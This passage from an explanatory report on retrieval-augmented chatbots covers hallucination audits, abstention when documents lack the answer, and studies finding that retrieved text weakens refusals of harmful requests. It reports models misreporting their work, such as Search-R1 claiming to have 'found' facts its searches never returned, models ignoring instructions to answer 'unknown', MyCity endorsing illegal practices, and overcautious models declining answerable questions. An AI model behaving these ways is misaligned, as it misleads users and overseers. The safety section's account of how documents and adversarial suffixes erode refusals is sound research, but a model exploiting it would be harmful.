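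The improved system had its own failures. In one case about a sick child, the model's initial reasoning favored parvovirus, so the system searched for evidence on parvovirus and missed the correct diagnosis, a tick-borne infection called ehrlichiosis.

Strong models may still benefit from retrieval despite these results, because benchmarks and published cases mostly test established medicine. They seldom require a guideline that changed last month, a hospital's own protocol or a patient's records, which are the main reasons for adding retrieval. The training data for the pharmacy's model may cover the general risk of ibuprofen in pregnancy, but it can't show which UK advice is current or what a particular shop has in stock. A builder can test whether retrieval helps by giving the same model real customer questions with and without it, and repeating the test whenever the model or the corpus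 changes.

### How accurate are the products?

In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford used 202 legal questions to test companies' claims that retrieval prevents invented sources. LexisNexis, for example, had advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%. GPT-4, which had no legal database to search, hallucinated on 43%.

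The legal tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 alone, but still did so often. Ask Practical Law AI also gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions, so its low hallucination rate came partly from not answering. The Stanford team included questions they expected to cause trouble, such as ones with a false assumption, so lawyers may see fewer errors in ordinary use. The companies have also had more than two years to improve the tools.

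Medical citations have similar problems. In 2025 another Stanford team, led by Kevin Wu, published SourceCheckup, a system that splits medical answers into statements and checks each one against its cited source. Using 800 questions, they found that even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's statements lacked support in the cited sources, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. Suzgun and colleagues put the share of unsupported statements in medical answers at 30% to 50%. These figures measure only whether the cited sources support the statements, so many of the unsupported ones may still be correct, but a patient could not confirm them by following the links.

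The largest audit of news assistants, the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), used a broader definition of error. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing and context, and for whether the assistant had added opinions or presented them as fact. They marked an issue as significant if it could materially mislead the user, according to a companion toolkit.

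They found a significant issue in 45% of answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Gemini did much worse than the others, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Almost all of that gap came from sourcing. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, it presented jokes from a satirical radio segment as fact. It linked to a British newspaper's video that contained none of the information.

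Results also varied with the type of question. Journalists found significant issues other than sourcing in 47% of answers about the still-changing death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar, compared with 9% of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. The assistants refused to answer only 0.5% of all questions, down from 3% in an earlier BBC study.

In a rough comparison with that earlier study, the share of answers reviewed by the BBC that had significant issues fell from 51% to 37%. The broadcasters' study appears to have had no successor by summer 2026, when Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 2025 figures. By then, the share of people who use chatbots for news had risen from 7% to 10% in the Reuters Institute's annual survey.

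Four of the six chatbots in the February 2026 test by Suzgun and colleagues scored above 90%, which seems to contradict the broadcasters' findings. Better models probably explain part of the difference, but the tests also measured different things. A chatbot could pass the 2026 test by choosing the right option, even if it cited a source that didn't support the choice. The journalists rated whole answers, in which one misleading link or missing piece of context could count as a significant issue.

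Suzgun and colleagues also found no clear relationship between citing sources and being right. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often of the chatbots but came third in accuracy, while GPT-5 cited a source in 97.8% of its answers and came fifth.

### Chatbots for public services

The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) has published unusually detailed results for GOV.UK Chat, its chatbot for questions about tax, benefits, visas and other government services. The chatbot searches only the guidance on the government's website. GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that the system uses metadata to favor current and authoritative pages, finds passages with embeddings, and then re-ranks them partly by document type. If the guidance covers only part of a question, the chatbot gives a partial answer and points the user to the most relevant page.

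GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two public pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a website, and in the second, 641 people asked 2,670 in the GOV.UK app over four weeks. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest assessment to 90% in the latest. GDS credits both its own changes and better underlying models, so the rise doesn't measure the effect of retrieval alone.

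Assessors, who worked alongside automated tools, counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards of published government content. Many of the answers they rejected were incomplete rather than false. However, GDS assessed its own product and gives no details to support its statement that GOV.UK Chat beats consumer assistants on government questions.

The chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure covers only the questions it answered, about 79 of every 100 in-scope questions received an accurate answer. GDS raised the answer rate partly by having the chatbot ask clarifying questions when a message was ambiguous.

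In a survey of people in the second pilot, 73% found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied, but GDS analyzed only 45 responses. Users waited an average of 10.7 seconds for an answer because GDS preferred slower models that made fewer mistakes.

GOV.UK Chat became available throughout the GOV.UK app in May 2026. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the app then had 563,000 registered users, who could choose whether to turn the chatbot on. In August, GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still described the chatbot as experimental.

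New York City had a worse experience with MyCity, a chatbot for business owners launched in October 2023. In March 2024 the news site The Markup found that it told users that illegal practices were allowed. For example, it said that employers could take a share of their workers' tips and that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. The city left it online with a warning that answers might be wrong. In early 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he planned to shut it down.

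The Markup collected examples rather than testing a representative sample, so its reporting gives no error rate to compare with GOV.UK Chat's. But it shows that using official sources doesn't guarantee lawful advice. Both errors also affect people other than the user. An employer who takes workers' tips may be happy with the answer and have no reason to check it.

### Who is responsible for a wrong answer?

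The 2024 Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* concerned a chatbot's incorrect answer about refunds. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot replied that customers could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. But it linked to a page on the airline's website that said the airline didn't give such refunds after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets, and Air Canada refused his claim.

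Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had said. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal said this implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected the argument. The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

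Air Canada did not disclose how its chatbot worked, and the chatbot may not have searched any documents, so the case is not evidence about retrieval. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. Its view of the link matters most for a builder. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. By the same reasoning, a pharmacy whose chatbot gives a pregnant customer bad advice might still be responsible even if the chatbot linked to the correct leaflet.

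### What the best models of 2026 still get wrong

FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that Google DeepMind introduced in December 2024, tests whether models keep to a document. A model receives a text of up to 32,000 tokens and has to write a long answer based only on it. Language models then disqualify answers that don't properly address the request, so that a model can't score well by saying very little, and check whether the document supports the remaining answers.

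A year later, Google included a new version of this test in a larger set that also covered stored knowledge, web search and questions about images. Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall score, 68.8%. That score is now a year old and covers much more than grounding, but even the newest models hallucinated in the October 2026 test of document summaries that Hobbs and Hinson report.

In ordinary use, chatbots seem to have more trouble finding the right document than reading it. Suzgun and colleagues had three language models classify the 1,497 errors in their February test. In 38.8% of them, the chatbot had found little or no relevant material. In another 32.7%, it had found a source on the right subject that gave different details. Only 3.3% came from misreading the right source, and in 8.2% the chatbot had overridden what it found with its own reasoning. These shares are approximate, because all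 three classifiers agreed on just over half of the errors.

Many of the near misses were reasonable answers to a slightly different question. For example, a BBC report in Hindi said that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but English-language sources gave 10% to 12%, and chatbots that found those sources repeated their figures. Such answers are fully grounded in the retrieved passage, so a checker that compares the two would pass them.

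This problem affected some users more than others. Average accuracy was 79.3% for questions in Hindi and 88.9% to 91.3% for the other five languages. Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, although all wrote it fluently. For Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news site. Part of the gap arose because the BBC's Hindi service covers more local stories, which were harder in every language.

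Mistakes in the question caused the largest drop. Suzgun and colleagues subtly changed a fact in some questions, as a user might by misremembering a story. Chatbots that had scored 88% to 96% on questions without errors scored 19% to 70% on these, and the most easily misled one accepted the false fact 64% of the time. Noticing the false fact did not guarantee a correct answer. The chatbot that noticed the most, 80%, came second in accuracy, behind one that noticed only 59% but was better at finding the right source.

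A pregnant pharmacy customer could easily make such a mistake by writing, "I know ibuprofen is fine until week 30, so how many can I take?" A search for the dose would find an accurate page, and the chatbot could answer from it without correcting the false belief.

Newer models have come out since February, so some of these gaps may have narrowed, but a more recent audit found related problems in answers about public life in the UK. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026, and its staff rated the answers to 22 of the questions. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims about sensitive subjects such as asylum support. But some answers presented outdated rules or figures as current, and the same chatbot could answer a question differently on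 different days.

Several chatbots also gave a single answer for the whole UK when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. A filter that selects UK documents wouldn't prevent this. If a customer in Glasgow asks what a prescription costs, the chatbot could quote the standard charge from an official, up-to-date UK page, although that charge applies only in England.

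## What does the model do when the documents lack the answer?

The pharmacy's corpus might have no page about prescriptions in Scotland. If a customer in Glasgow asks what a prescription costs, the search will still return five passages, because a retriever ranks whatever the corpus contains and passes on the top k. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) contrasts this with a web cache, which reports a miss when it doesn't hold the requested page. A retriever gives no such signal, so the model gets five passages about prescription charges and no sign that the corpus lacks the one it needs.

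A minimum match score wouldn't reliably fix this, because a page on the English charge can score about as well as a page on Scotland would.

### Relevance, entailment and sufficient context

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context C, here the five passages, as sufficient for a question Q if some answer A′ is plausible given the information in C. "Plausible" means that A′ could be an answer to the question, so the answer to a question about a birthplace must be a place.

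For the question "What country does Ali live in?", the passage "Ali lives in Paris" is relevant but not sufficient, because Ali could live in Paris, France, or Paris, Texas. If the context adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, it becomes sufficient, since no train runs from Texas to France.

The claim checkers described earlier test for entailment, which means they take an answer, such as "Ali lives in France", and check whether the passage supports it. Testing for sufficiency doesn't require an answer, so a system can do it before the model has written anything. A sufficient passage can still be false, though, just as a grounded answer can.

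The result also depends on which version of the question the system checks. "Adults can take ibuprofen for back pain" is sufficient for "can I take ibuprofen for my back?" but not when the person asking is 24 weeks pregnant. The pharmacy should therefore run the check on the rewritten question, which includes the pregnancy. Otherwise a context that lacks the warning will pass.

The retrieved passages can fall short because they cover only part of the question, because they discuss the subject without giving the answer, or because the answer is spread over several passages and one is missing. Chen, Hua and Xiao give the example of asking when the director of the film *Parasite* was born. The system needs one passage naming Bong Joon-ho as the director and another giving his birth year, 1969. If the retriever returns a passage about an award the film won in 2019 instead of the one with his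 birth year, both passages are about the film, but the only year they mention is 2019.

### What models do with too little information

Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label contexts as sufficient or insufficient to answer a question. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. On Musique, a set of questions that require combining two to four facts, it labeled 55.4% of the contexts supplied with the questions as insufficient.

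Models from 2024 abstained less often with retrieval than without it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context at all may make a model more confident.

Retrieval makes many questions answerable, so a drop in abstention isn't bad in itself. Gemini's 100% came from FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time, where 77.4% of the retrieved contexts were sufficient. The problem is the wrong answers to the remaining questions. In the 115 human-labeled cases, Gemini answered wrongly on 40.4% of those with insufficient context, Claude on 36.5% and GPT-4o on 15.4%.

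A system that abstains whenever the context is insufficient can lose many correct answers. On the larger question sets, the leading models were right on 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient context. Joren and colleagues think stored knowledge explains most of these correct answers. Some were to yes-or-no questions, which a model can guess. In other cases, the passages supplied one fact and the model added the rest. For example, one context described *Mickey's Safari in Letterland* as a video game and named Walt Disney as the voice of Mickey Mouse, and the model only had to infer that the game belonged to the Mickey Mouse series.

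The number of correct answers lost by abstaining varies widely with the questions. In the human-labeled cases, the models correctly answered only 8% to 23% of the questions with insufficient context, so abstaining on all of them would have lost relatively few correct answers.

Newer evidence suggests that retrieval can also help models abstain, meaning respond that they don't know. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) wrote questions about the video game Minecraft and had models retrieve passages from its wiki as it stood on March 31, 2025. For 300 questions, the answer appeared only on pages created later. Across 40 combinations of model and settings, models abstained on 17.1% of these questions without retrieval and 56.4% with five retrieved passages.

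This is consistent with the 2024 results because Joren and colleagues counted abstentions on all questions, including those that retrieval had made answerable, while Thakur and colleagues counted only questions that the documents couldn't answer. Related passages may help a model detect that the answer is missing. When asked about copper horse armor, one model responded that its passages listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond.

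Thakur and colleagues did not count an answer as an abstention if the model denied, without evidence, that the thing asked about existed. For example, Qwen3 32B said that copper horse armor "is not a recognized item in the game" and therefore gives 0 armor points. The correct answer was 4. Models made such denials in 32.4% of cases without retrieval and 13.8% with it. A pharmacy chatbot that did this might tell a customer that a newly licensed medicine doesn't exist.

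Letting models request up to two more rounds of retrieval lowered correct abstention from 56.4% to 46.4% and barely changed accuracy on answerable questions. For example, one model correctly abstained on a question about a "Sulfur Cube" after one search, but after searching further it answered from a passage about Magma Cubes. Adding query rewriting and re-ranking also lowered correct abstention for all twelve models tested.

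*Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google system that keeps searching until it has sufficient context. This should help when the missing fact is elsewhere in the corpus, for example when one document names the server a project uses and another lists its specifications. When no document has the fact, each extra search can add more text on related subjects, so the system needs a rule for when to stop without an answer.

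Telling models to abstain doesn't solve the problem either. Chen, Hua and Xiao told twelve open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence, and they declined up to 29.7% of those with sufficient evidence. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have declined, but declined more than 60% of the answerable ones.

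### Combining sufficiency with confidence

Joren and colleagues propose selective generation, which uses both the sufficiency label and the model's confidence to decide whether to answer. A separate, smaller model labels the context as sufficient (s = 1) or insufficient (s = 0), and the answering model estimates the probability c that its answer is right. A logistic regression, fitted to questions with known answers, then combines the two. In terms of the chance that the answer is right, it has the form

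p(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₀ + w₁c + w₂s)))

The system answers if its estimated probability of being right is above a threshold, and otherwise abstains. With a higher threshold, it gives fewer answers, but a larger share of them should be right.

Suppose the fitted weights are w₀ = −2, w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 1.5, and the threshold is 0.7. With a confidence of 0.8, the formula gives 0.87 if the context is sufficient and 0.60 if it isn't, so the system answers only in the first case. With a confidence of 0.98, it gives 0.72 even if the context is insufficient, so the system answers using what the model learned in training.

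Adding the label raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2% to 10%, compared with using confidence alone. The gain was largest for Gemma 2 27B on HotpotQA, another set of questions that require combining facts. For the same model on Musique, the regression gave the label no weight, so there was no gain. A pharmacy might use this method for questions about its shops but require sufficient context for any advice about medicines, however confident the model is.

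In 2024, Joren and colleagues tried to train a small Mistral model to abstain by fine-tuning it on examples in which they had replaced 20% of the answers with "I don't know". But the model abstained less often on Musique after the training, on about 2% of questions, down from 11.8% before. This is probably because most of the examples still trained it to answer.

*Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026) reports better results from training a model on several versions of each question, paired with passages that support an answer, conflict with one another or give no support. The model learned to abstain when retrieval failed, with no measurable loss of accuracy on supported questions. It is still unclear whether this works when the passages contain only part of the answer.

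Some models trained to abstain become too cautious. In Thakur and colleagues' test, Trust-Align 3B abstained correctly on 89.3% of unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was built from. But Trust-Align 3B attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions.

### A search tool that can report a miss

Another approach is to leave the model as it is and change what the search tool returns. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) tested this in October with seven search agents that could query 21 million Wikipedia passages up to eight times per question.

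The model received each of the 557 questions twice, once with the full index and once without the passages that answered it. For the second version, the tool left out every passage from the relevant articles and any other passage that contained the answer's wording, so a right answer could come only from the model's stored knowledge.

In the main test, the tool knew which questions were unanswerable and returned a message instead of passages. Nothing in the agents' instructions mentioned that this could happen. Chandradevan and colleagues call the message a refusal, but it has nothing to do with harmful requests. They tried five wordings. Averaged over Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5, the agents abstained on this share of the unanswerable questions:

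| What the tool returned | Abstention (%) |
|---|---|
| The usual passages | 24.4 |
| The usual passages with a low-confidence warning | 29.2 |
| An empty list | 79.4 |
| A bare code for "no result" | 79.5 |
| The code and an explanation that the index may lack the information | 83.7 |
| The same, with advice to try another query or answer "unknown" | 92.5 |

With the explanation, wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5%. The soft warning did little, probably because the agents still had passages to draw on. When the tool kept returning passages, a prompt telling the agents to answer "unknown" if they lacked supporting evidence raised abstention only to 32.3%.

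The average combines agents that behaved very differently. With the explanation, Qwen3-32B abstained on nearly every unanswerable question. Haiku 4.5 abstained on 80.3% of those from HotpotQA but only 34.2% of those from Natural Questions, the set of real Google queries. Adding the advice raised its Natural Questions figure to 69.6%.

The tool's message raised the average abstention rate of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 only from 1.4% to 3.2%, and they answered 39% of the unanswerable questions correctly from stored knowledge. The instruction in the prompt worked better for these two models, but it raised abstention only to 17.3%.

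Search-R1, a small model trained to search, abstained on less than 1% of the questions. Its training had rewarded correct answers but never abstention. When a search failed to find the answer, the model often claimed to have found something. In one case, it wrote that it had "found out" that Polonius was the father of Laertes, which is true in *Hamlet* but had not appeared in the results of any of its four searches.

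### Is it a fault to answer from stored knowledge?

Whether a model should answer from its own knowledge when the documents lack the answer depends on what the operator promised. The agents' prompt included an instruction to answer "using the search tool", but no rule against using what they already knew. A general assistant that gives a right answer after a failed search has arguably done what its user wanted. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 are harder to excuse when they had instructions to reply "unknown" if they lacked evidence, because they usually answered anyway.

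Even where the model is allowed to use stored knowledge, users need some way to judge the answer, because they can't tell from a confident reply alone whether it is right. After the tool reported a miss, the two models gave wrong or hedged answers to about 43% of the questions, slightly more than they got right. The true share of errors is probably lower, because the automatic scoring marked some right answers as wrong.

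A company that sells a chatbot for searching documents makes a narrower promise, which *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) describes as "answer from my documents or say you cannot." Any answer the documents don't support breaks that promise, even if it is true. The researchers gave three commercial systems 1,000 questions and asked each question three times. The corpus had no answer to 18 of the questions.

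Google's system answered the 18 questions 98.1% of the time, OpenAI's 22.2% and CustomGPT.ai's 16.7%. The sample is small, and Do Rosario and colleagues work for CustomGPT.ai, but the gap between Google's system and the other two is too large to be chance. A plain accuracy score would have favored Google's system, because all three were right on 97% to 98% of the questions they answered, and 33 of Google's 53 unsupported answers were judged correct.

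Do Rosario and colleagues therefore score a right answer as 1, a wrong one as −k and an abstention as 0. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − k(1 − p)

which is above zero only if p is greater than k/(k + 1). With k = 4, the value they used, a system should answer only if it is more than 80% sure. For a question about opening hours, a pharmacy might set k at 1, which makes the threshold 50%. For a question about medicines in pregnancy, it might set k at 99, which makes it 99%.

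A model's stored knowledge is also least useful for the recent and local facts that a corpus is meant to supply. The questions in the search-tool experiment covered subjects well documented on Wikipedia, which the models had probably learned about in training. Without documents, no model correctly answered more than 19.8% of the Minecraft questions about later additions to the game, and Thakur and colleagues attribute even those correct answers to guesses based on older rules.

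The pharmacy implies that its chatbot's answers about medicines are supported by approved leaflets, so when the leaflets lack an answer, the chatbot should abstain and refer the customer to the pharmacist. A general assistant could instead answer and state clearly that its search found nothing.

### What a real detector costs

In the main test, the tool always had perfect information about whether the answer was missing. A real tool needs a detector for this, and Chandradevan and colleagues tried several. The detector that caught the most misses used Qwen3-8B to judge each retrieved passage, dropped those that couldn't support an answer and reported a miss if none remained. On the Natural Questions set, with Qwen3-8B also as the agent, it reported a miss for 61% of the unanswerable questions and 28% of the answerable ones.

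Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot receives 1,000 questions, and the corpus lacks the answer to 100 of them. At those rates, the detector would correctly stop 61 and let 39 through. It would also wrongly stop 252 of the 900 answerable questions, so about four in five of the questions it stopped would be answerable. If half the questions were unanswerable, it would correctly stop 305 and wrongly stop 140. Whether the detector suits a chatbot therefore depends partly on the share of questions that the corpus can't answer.

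Less aggressive detectors raise fewer false alarms but miss more of the gaps. For the same 1,000 questions, the measured rates would give:

| Detector | Unanswerable questions caught (of 100) | Answerable questions wrongly stopped (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that judges each passage | 61 | 252 |
| Re-ranker, looser setting | 46 | 74 |
| Re-ranker, stricter setting | 26 | 39 |
| Pattern of BM25 scores | 16 | 49 |

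The last column overstates the harm, because an agent can search again after a false alarm and might have answered some of the wrongly flagged questions incorrectly anyway. With the language-model detector, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on answerable questions fell only from 31.5% to 30.4%, or about 10 fewer right answers out of 900, but it abstained on about 38 more of the 100 unanswerable questions.

A more accurate agent can lose more right answers to the detector. On HotpotQA, the same detector lowered Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 54.0% to 45.3%, which would mean about 78 fewer right answers out of 900, and added only about 17 abstentions per 100 unanswerable questions. Builders should therefore test the detector with the model that will use it.

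Other detectors face the same trade-off. The judge in *S2G-RAG* (2026) wrongly accepted only 6.44% of insufficient contexts, but it rejected 31.6% of sufficient ones. Chen, Hua and Xiao built a fast detector that ranked sufficient evidence above insufficient evidence 83.7% of the time, versus 78.4% for a prompted GPT-6 Luna. When they used the detector to decide whether their twelve models should answer, the share of questions answered fell from 63.6% to 51.1% when the evidence was insufficient, and from 86.1% to 78.3% when it was sufficient.

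Builders who can see a model's internal activity can also use it to detect when the documents lack the answer. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activity of a single layer in each of 16 models to detect whether the evidence was sufficient, insufficient or contradictory. The classifiers reached up to 91% accuracy and cut false answers by up to 75% compared with the best prompt. This suggests that a model's activity often contains information about missing evidence even when the model answers anyway. Builders who rent a closed model usually can't see that activity.

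To test any of these detectors on its own corpus, the pharmacy needs questions that its documents can't answer. Removing the leaflet that a question was written for may not be enough, since another page may give the same advice. In the search-tool experiment, 748 Natural Questions items reached the final check, but for 491 of them the answer's wording still appeared in the top 50 passages after the relevant articles were removed.

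Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, studied contexts that lacked the passage labeled as correct but still contained the answer. A small model answered 62% to 67% of the questions correctly with these contexts and 1% without documents. A test that treated those questions as unanswerable would count the model's correct, supported answers as failures to abstain.

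## Does retrieval make a model more willing to answer harmful requests?

In most published tests, retrieval makes models more willing to answer harmful requests. Many models that refuse such requests without documents answer more of them once the system adds relevant text, even if that text is harmless. The size of the effect depends heavily on the model, and most of the models tested are small or date from 2025 or earlier.

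This applies to the pharmacy even though its leaflets contain no dangerous instructions. They warn about overdoses and codeine dependence, so a request for help misusing a medicine will usually retrieve text on the subject.

### Harmless documents, harmful answers

An and colleagues took 5,592 harmful questions from existing safety tests and used BM25 to find five Wikipedia paragraphs for each. The questions covered 16 categories of risk, such as malware, adult content and political campaigning. Eleven models answered them in three settings: from stored knowledge alone, told to use only the paragraphs, and told to use both the paragraphs and stored knowledge. The harmful-answer rate is the share of responses that Llama Guard 2, a guardrail model from Meta, classified as unsafe.

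The rate changed markedly in eight of the eleven models. In Llama-3-8B, which almost never answered harmful questions without documents, it rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. To see whether harmful paragraphs were to blame, An and colleagues had two models check the documents and counted a paragraph as harmful only if both flagged it. Just 5.3% of the sets of five contained a harmful paragraph. The harmful-answer rates for some of the models, in percent, were:

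| Model | No documents | Harmless documents | At least one harmful document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8 | 6.9 | 34.6 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |
| Zephyr | 38.5 | 36.7 | 76.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |

A harmful document made a harmful answer much more likely, but such documents were rare. For Llama-3-8B, about 5,296 questions came with harmless documents and 296 with at least one harmful one. At the rates in the table, the model gave about 418 harmful answers to the first group and 93 to the second, so 81.8% of its harmful answers came with harmless documents. Removing the harmful documents from the corpus would have reduced the total only from about 511 to about 441, assuming the model then answered the 296 questions as it did the rest.

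The last three models in the table hardly changed, each for a different reason. Zephyr, a version of Mistral without the safety training, answered more than a third of the harmful questions either way. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most robust, answering about 1% of them with documents. Gemma-7B looked safe only because it often failed to find answers that were in the documents. It answered 42.5% of harmless questions correctly, while the other models scored between 63.6% and 77.8%.

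Retrieval also widened the range of harmful answers. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe responses in 7 of the 16 categories without documents and in all 16 with them. In some of these categories, such as unlicensed legal advice and tailored financial advice, whether an answer is harmful depends on the setting. An and colleagues acknowledge that answering legal questions may be acceptable if the corpus consists of statutes. The operator of an advice service would have to decide which of these answers are harmful.

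### What the instruction and the number of documents change

The harmful-answer rate was almost the same whether the prompt told the model to use only the documents or to use its own knowledge as well. An and colleagues read a sample of the harmful answers that came with harmless documents. In some, the model put information from the documents to a harmful use, for example by turning a description of a police method into advice on evading the police. In others, it added harmful details from its own knowledge, despite the instruction to use only the documents.

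Llama-3-8B usually kept to the documents when the question was harmless. When given random paragraphs, it answered only 0.3% of the harmless questions correctly, so it was barely using its stored knowledge. A general failure to follow the instruction is therefore an unlikely explanation for its behavior on harmful questions. An and colleagues suspect that the cause is safety training, which mostly teaches models to refuse questions that come without documents. A request to summarize documents looks like a different task, and once the model starts to answer, it may also draw on its stored knowledge.

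Giving the models fewer documents doesn't solve the problem, because a single paragraph was enough to change their behavior noticeably. More paragraphs tended to raise the harmful-answer rate further.

Retrieval did disrupt one kind of attack. Attackers can use software to find a string of text that makes a model answer a harmful question when added to it. Most of the strings that An and colleagues found using Llama-3-8B without documents in the prompt stopped working when documents were added. Strings tuned with documents in the prompt worked better, but adding one to the question changed which documents the retriever found, which weakened the attack. A test that uses only known attacks could therefore make a retrieval system look safer than it is.

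### Search agents refuse less often

An and colleagues supplied the same kind of paragraphs for every question. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, instead tested agents that could decide whether to search and what to search for. They used four small open models and GPT-4o mini, and let each search either Wikipedia or the web. They also tested versions of the open models without the ability to refuse. The refusal rates on the harder of their two sets of harmful requests, in percent, were:

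| Model | No search | Wikipedia | Web | Web, with safety prompt | Refusals disabled, no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90 | 62 | 67 | 65 | 10 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82 | 65 | 62 | 79 | 58 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88 | 63 | 61 | 79 | 24 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 86 | 57 | 57 | 55 | 46 |
| GPT-4o mini | 75 | 68 | 57 | 73 | – |

Web search lowered the refusal rates of all five models by 18 to 29 points. The figures are rough, with margins of error between 6 and 12 points. A safety prompt told the agent to consider ethical and legal concerns before searching and to check its answer afterward. It restored most of the lost refusals in three models and none in the other two.

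In Yu and colleagues' table, every search agent refused harmful requests more often than the same model with its refusals disabled. These results don't support their claim that search agents often behave less safely than models with their refusals disabled. The claim fits their tests of social bias better. On one of those, Llama refused 46% of the time with web search and 74% with its refusals disabled.

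They also varied how much the Llama agent retrieved and how accurately it searched. An agent that fetched just one document refused much less often than the model alone, and fetching ten documents in each of four rounds lowered the refusal rate only slightly further. Tripling the search's accuracy, as measured on a separate test, made the agent no less safe. Answers to 250 harmless prompts were about as safe with search as without it.

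From this, Yu and colleagues conclude that the loss of safety is "largely independent of retrieved context itself." Their experiments don't fully support that conclusion. They changed the amount and accuracy of the retrieved text, but the agents were still searching for text related to the request. The agents also had extra instructions to search and answer, which could have made them less likely to refuse, regardless of what the search returned. To test whether the content matters, researchers also need to give the model irrelevant documents, as two studies from 2026 did.

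### The answer, the topic or just more text?

RAG-Safety-Bench, which Indira Saravanan and Fraser released in September 2026, separates these possibilities by using documents chosen in advance. Its main version has 346 harmful questions in 20 categories, from fraud to chemical weapons. Each model receives every question under four conditions: without documents, with a Wikipedia article that contains at least part of the answer, with articles on the same topic that don't contain it, and with random harmless articles. The prompts with documents include an instruction to use only those documents.

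They first measured how often the response contained the harmful information requested. The percentages were:

| Model | No documents | Article with the answer | On topic, without the answer | Random articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
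| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

Three guardrail models also classified each response as harmful or not, by majority vote. For all five models, the harmful-answer rate was highest when an article contained the answer and lowest with random articles. With on-topic articles that lacked the answer, the rate was about the same as without documents, or lower, for Gemma, Llama and Ministral. It was slightly higher for Phi-4 and clearly higher for Qwen.

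The low rate with random articles is evidence against the idea that extra text alone weakens a model's safety training. The random condition usually included three articles and the answer condition only one, so its inputs were not generally shorter. But each article was capped at about 12,000 characters, and much longer inputs could still have an effect.

Qwen's behavior matches the second pattern that An and colleagues noticed. When asked about a chemical weapon without documents, it refused. With on-topic articles, it said they lacked the information, then described what to do anyway. With random articles, it said the same thing and stopped. The share of Qwen's responses that contained the requested information was only 1.4 percentage points higher with on-topic articles than without documents, so some of its additional harmful answers probably gave other details, which may or may not have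 been correct.

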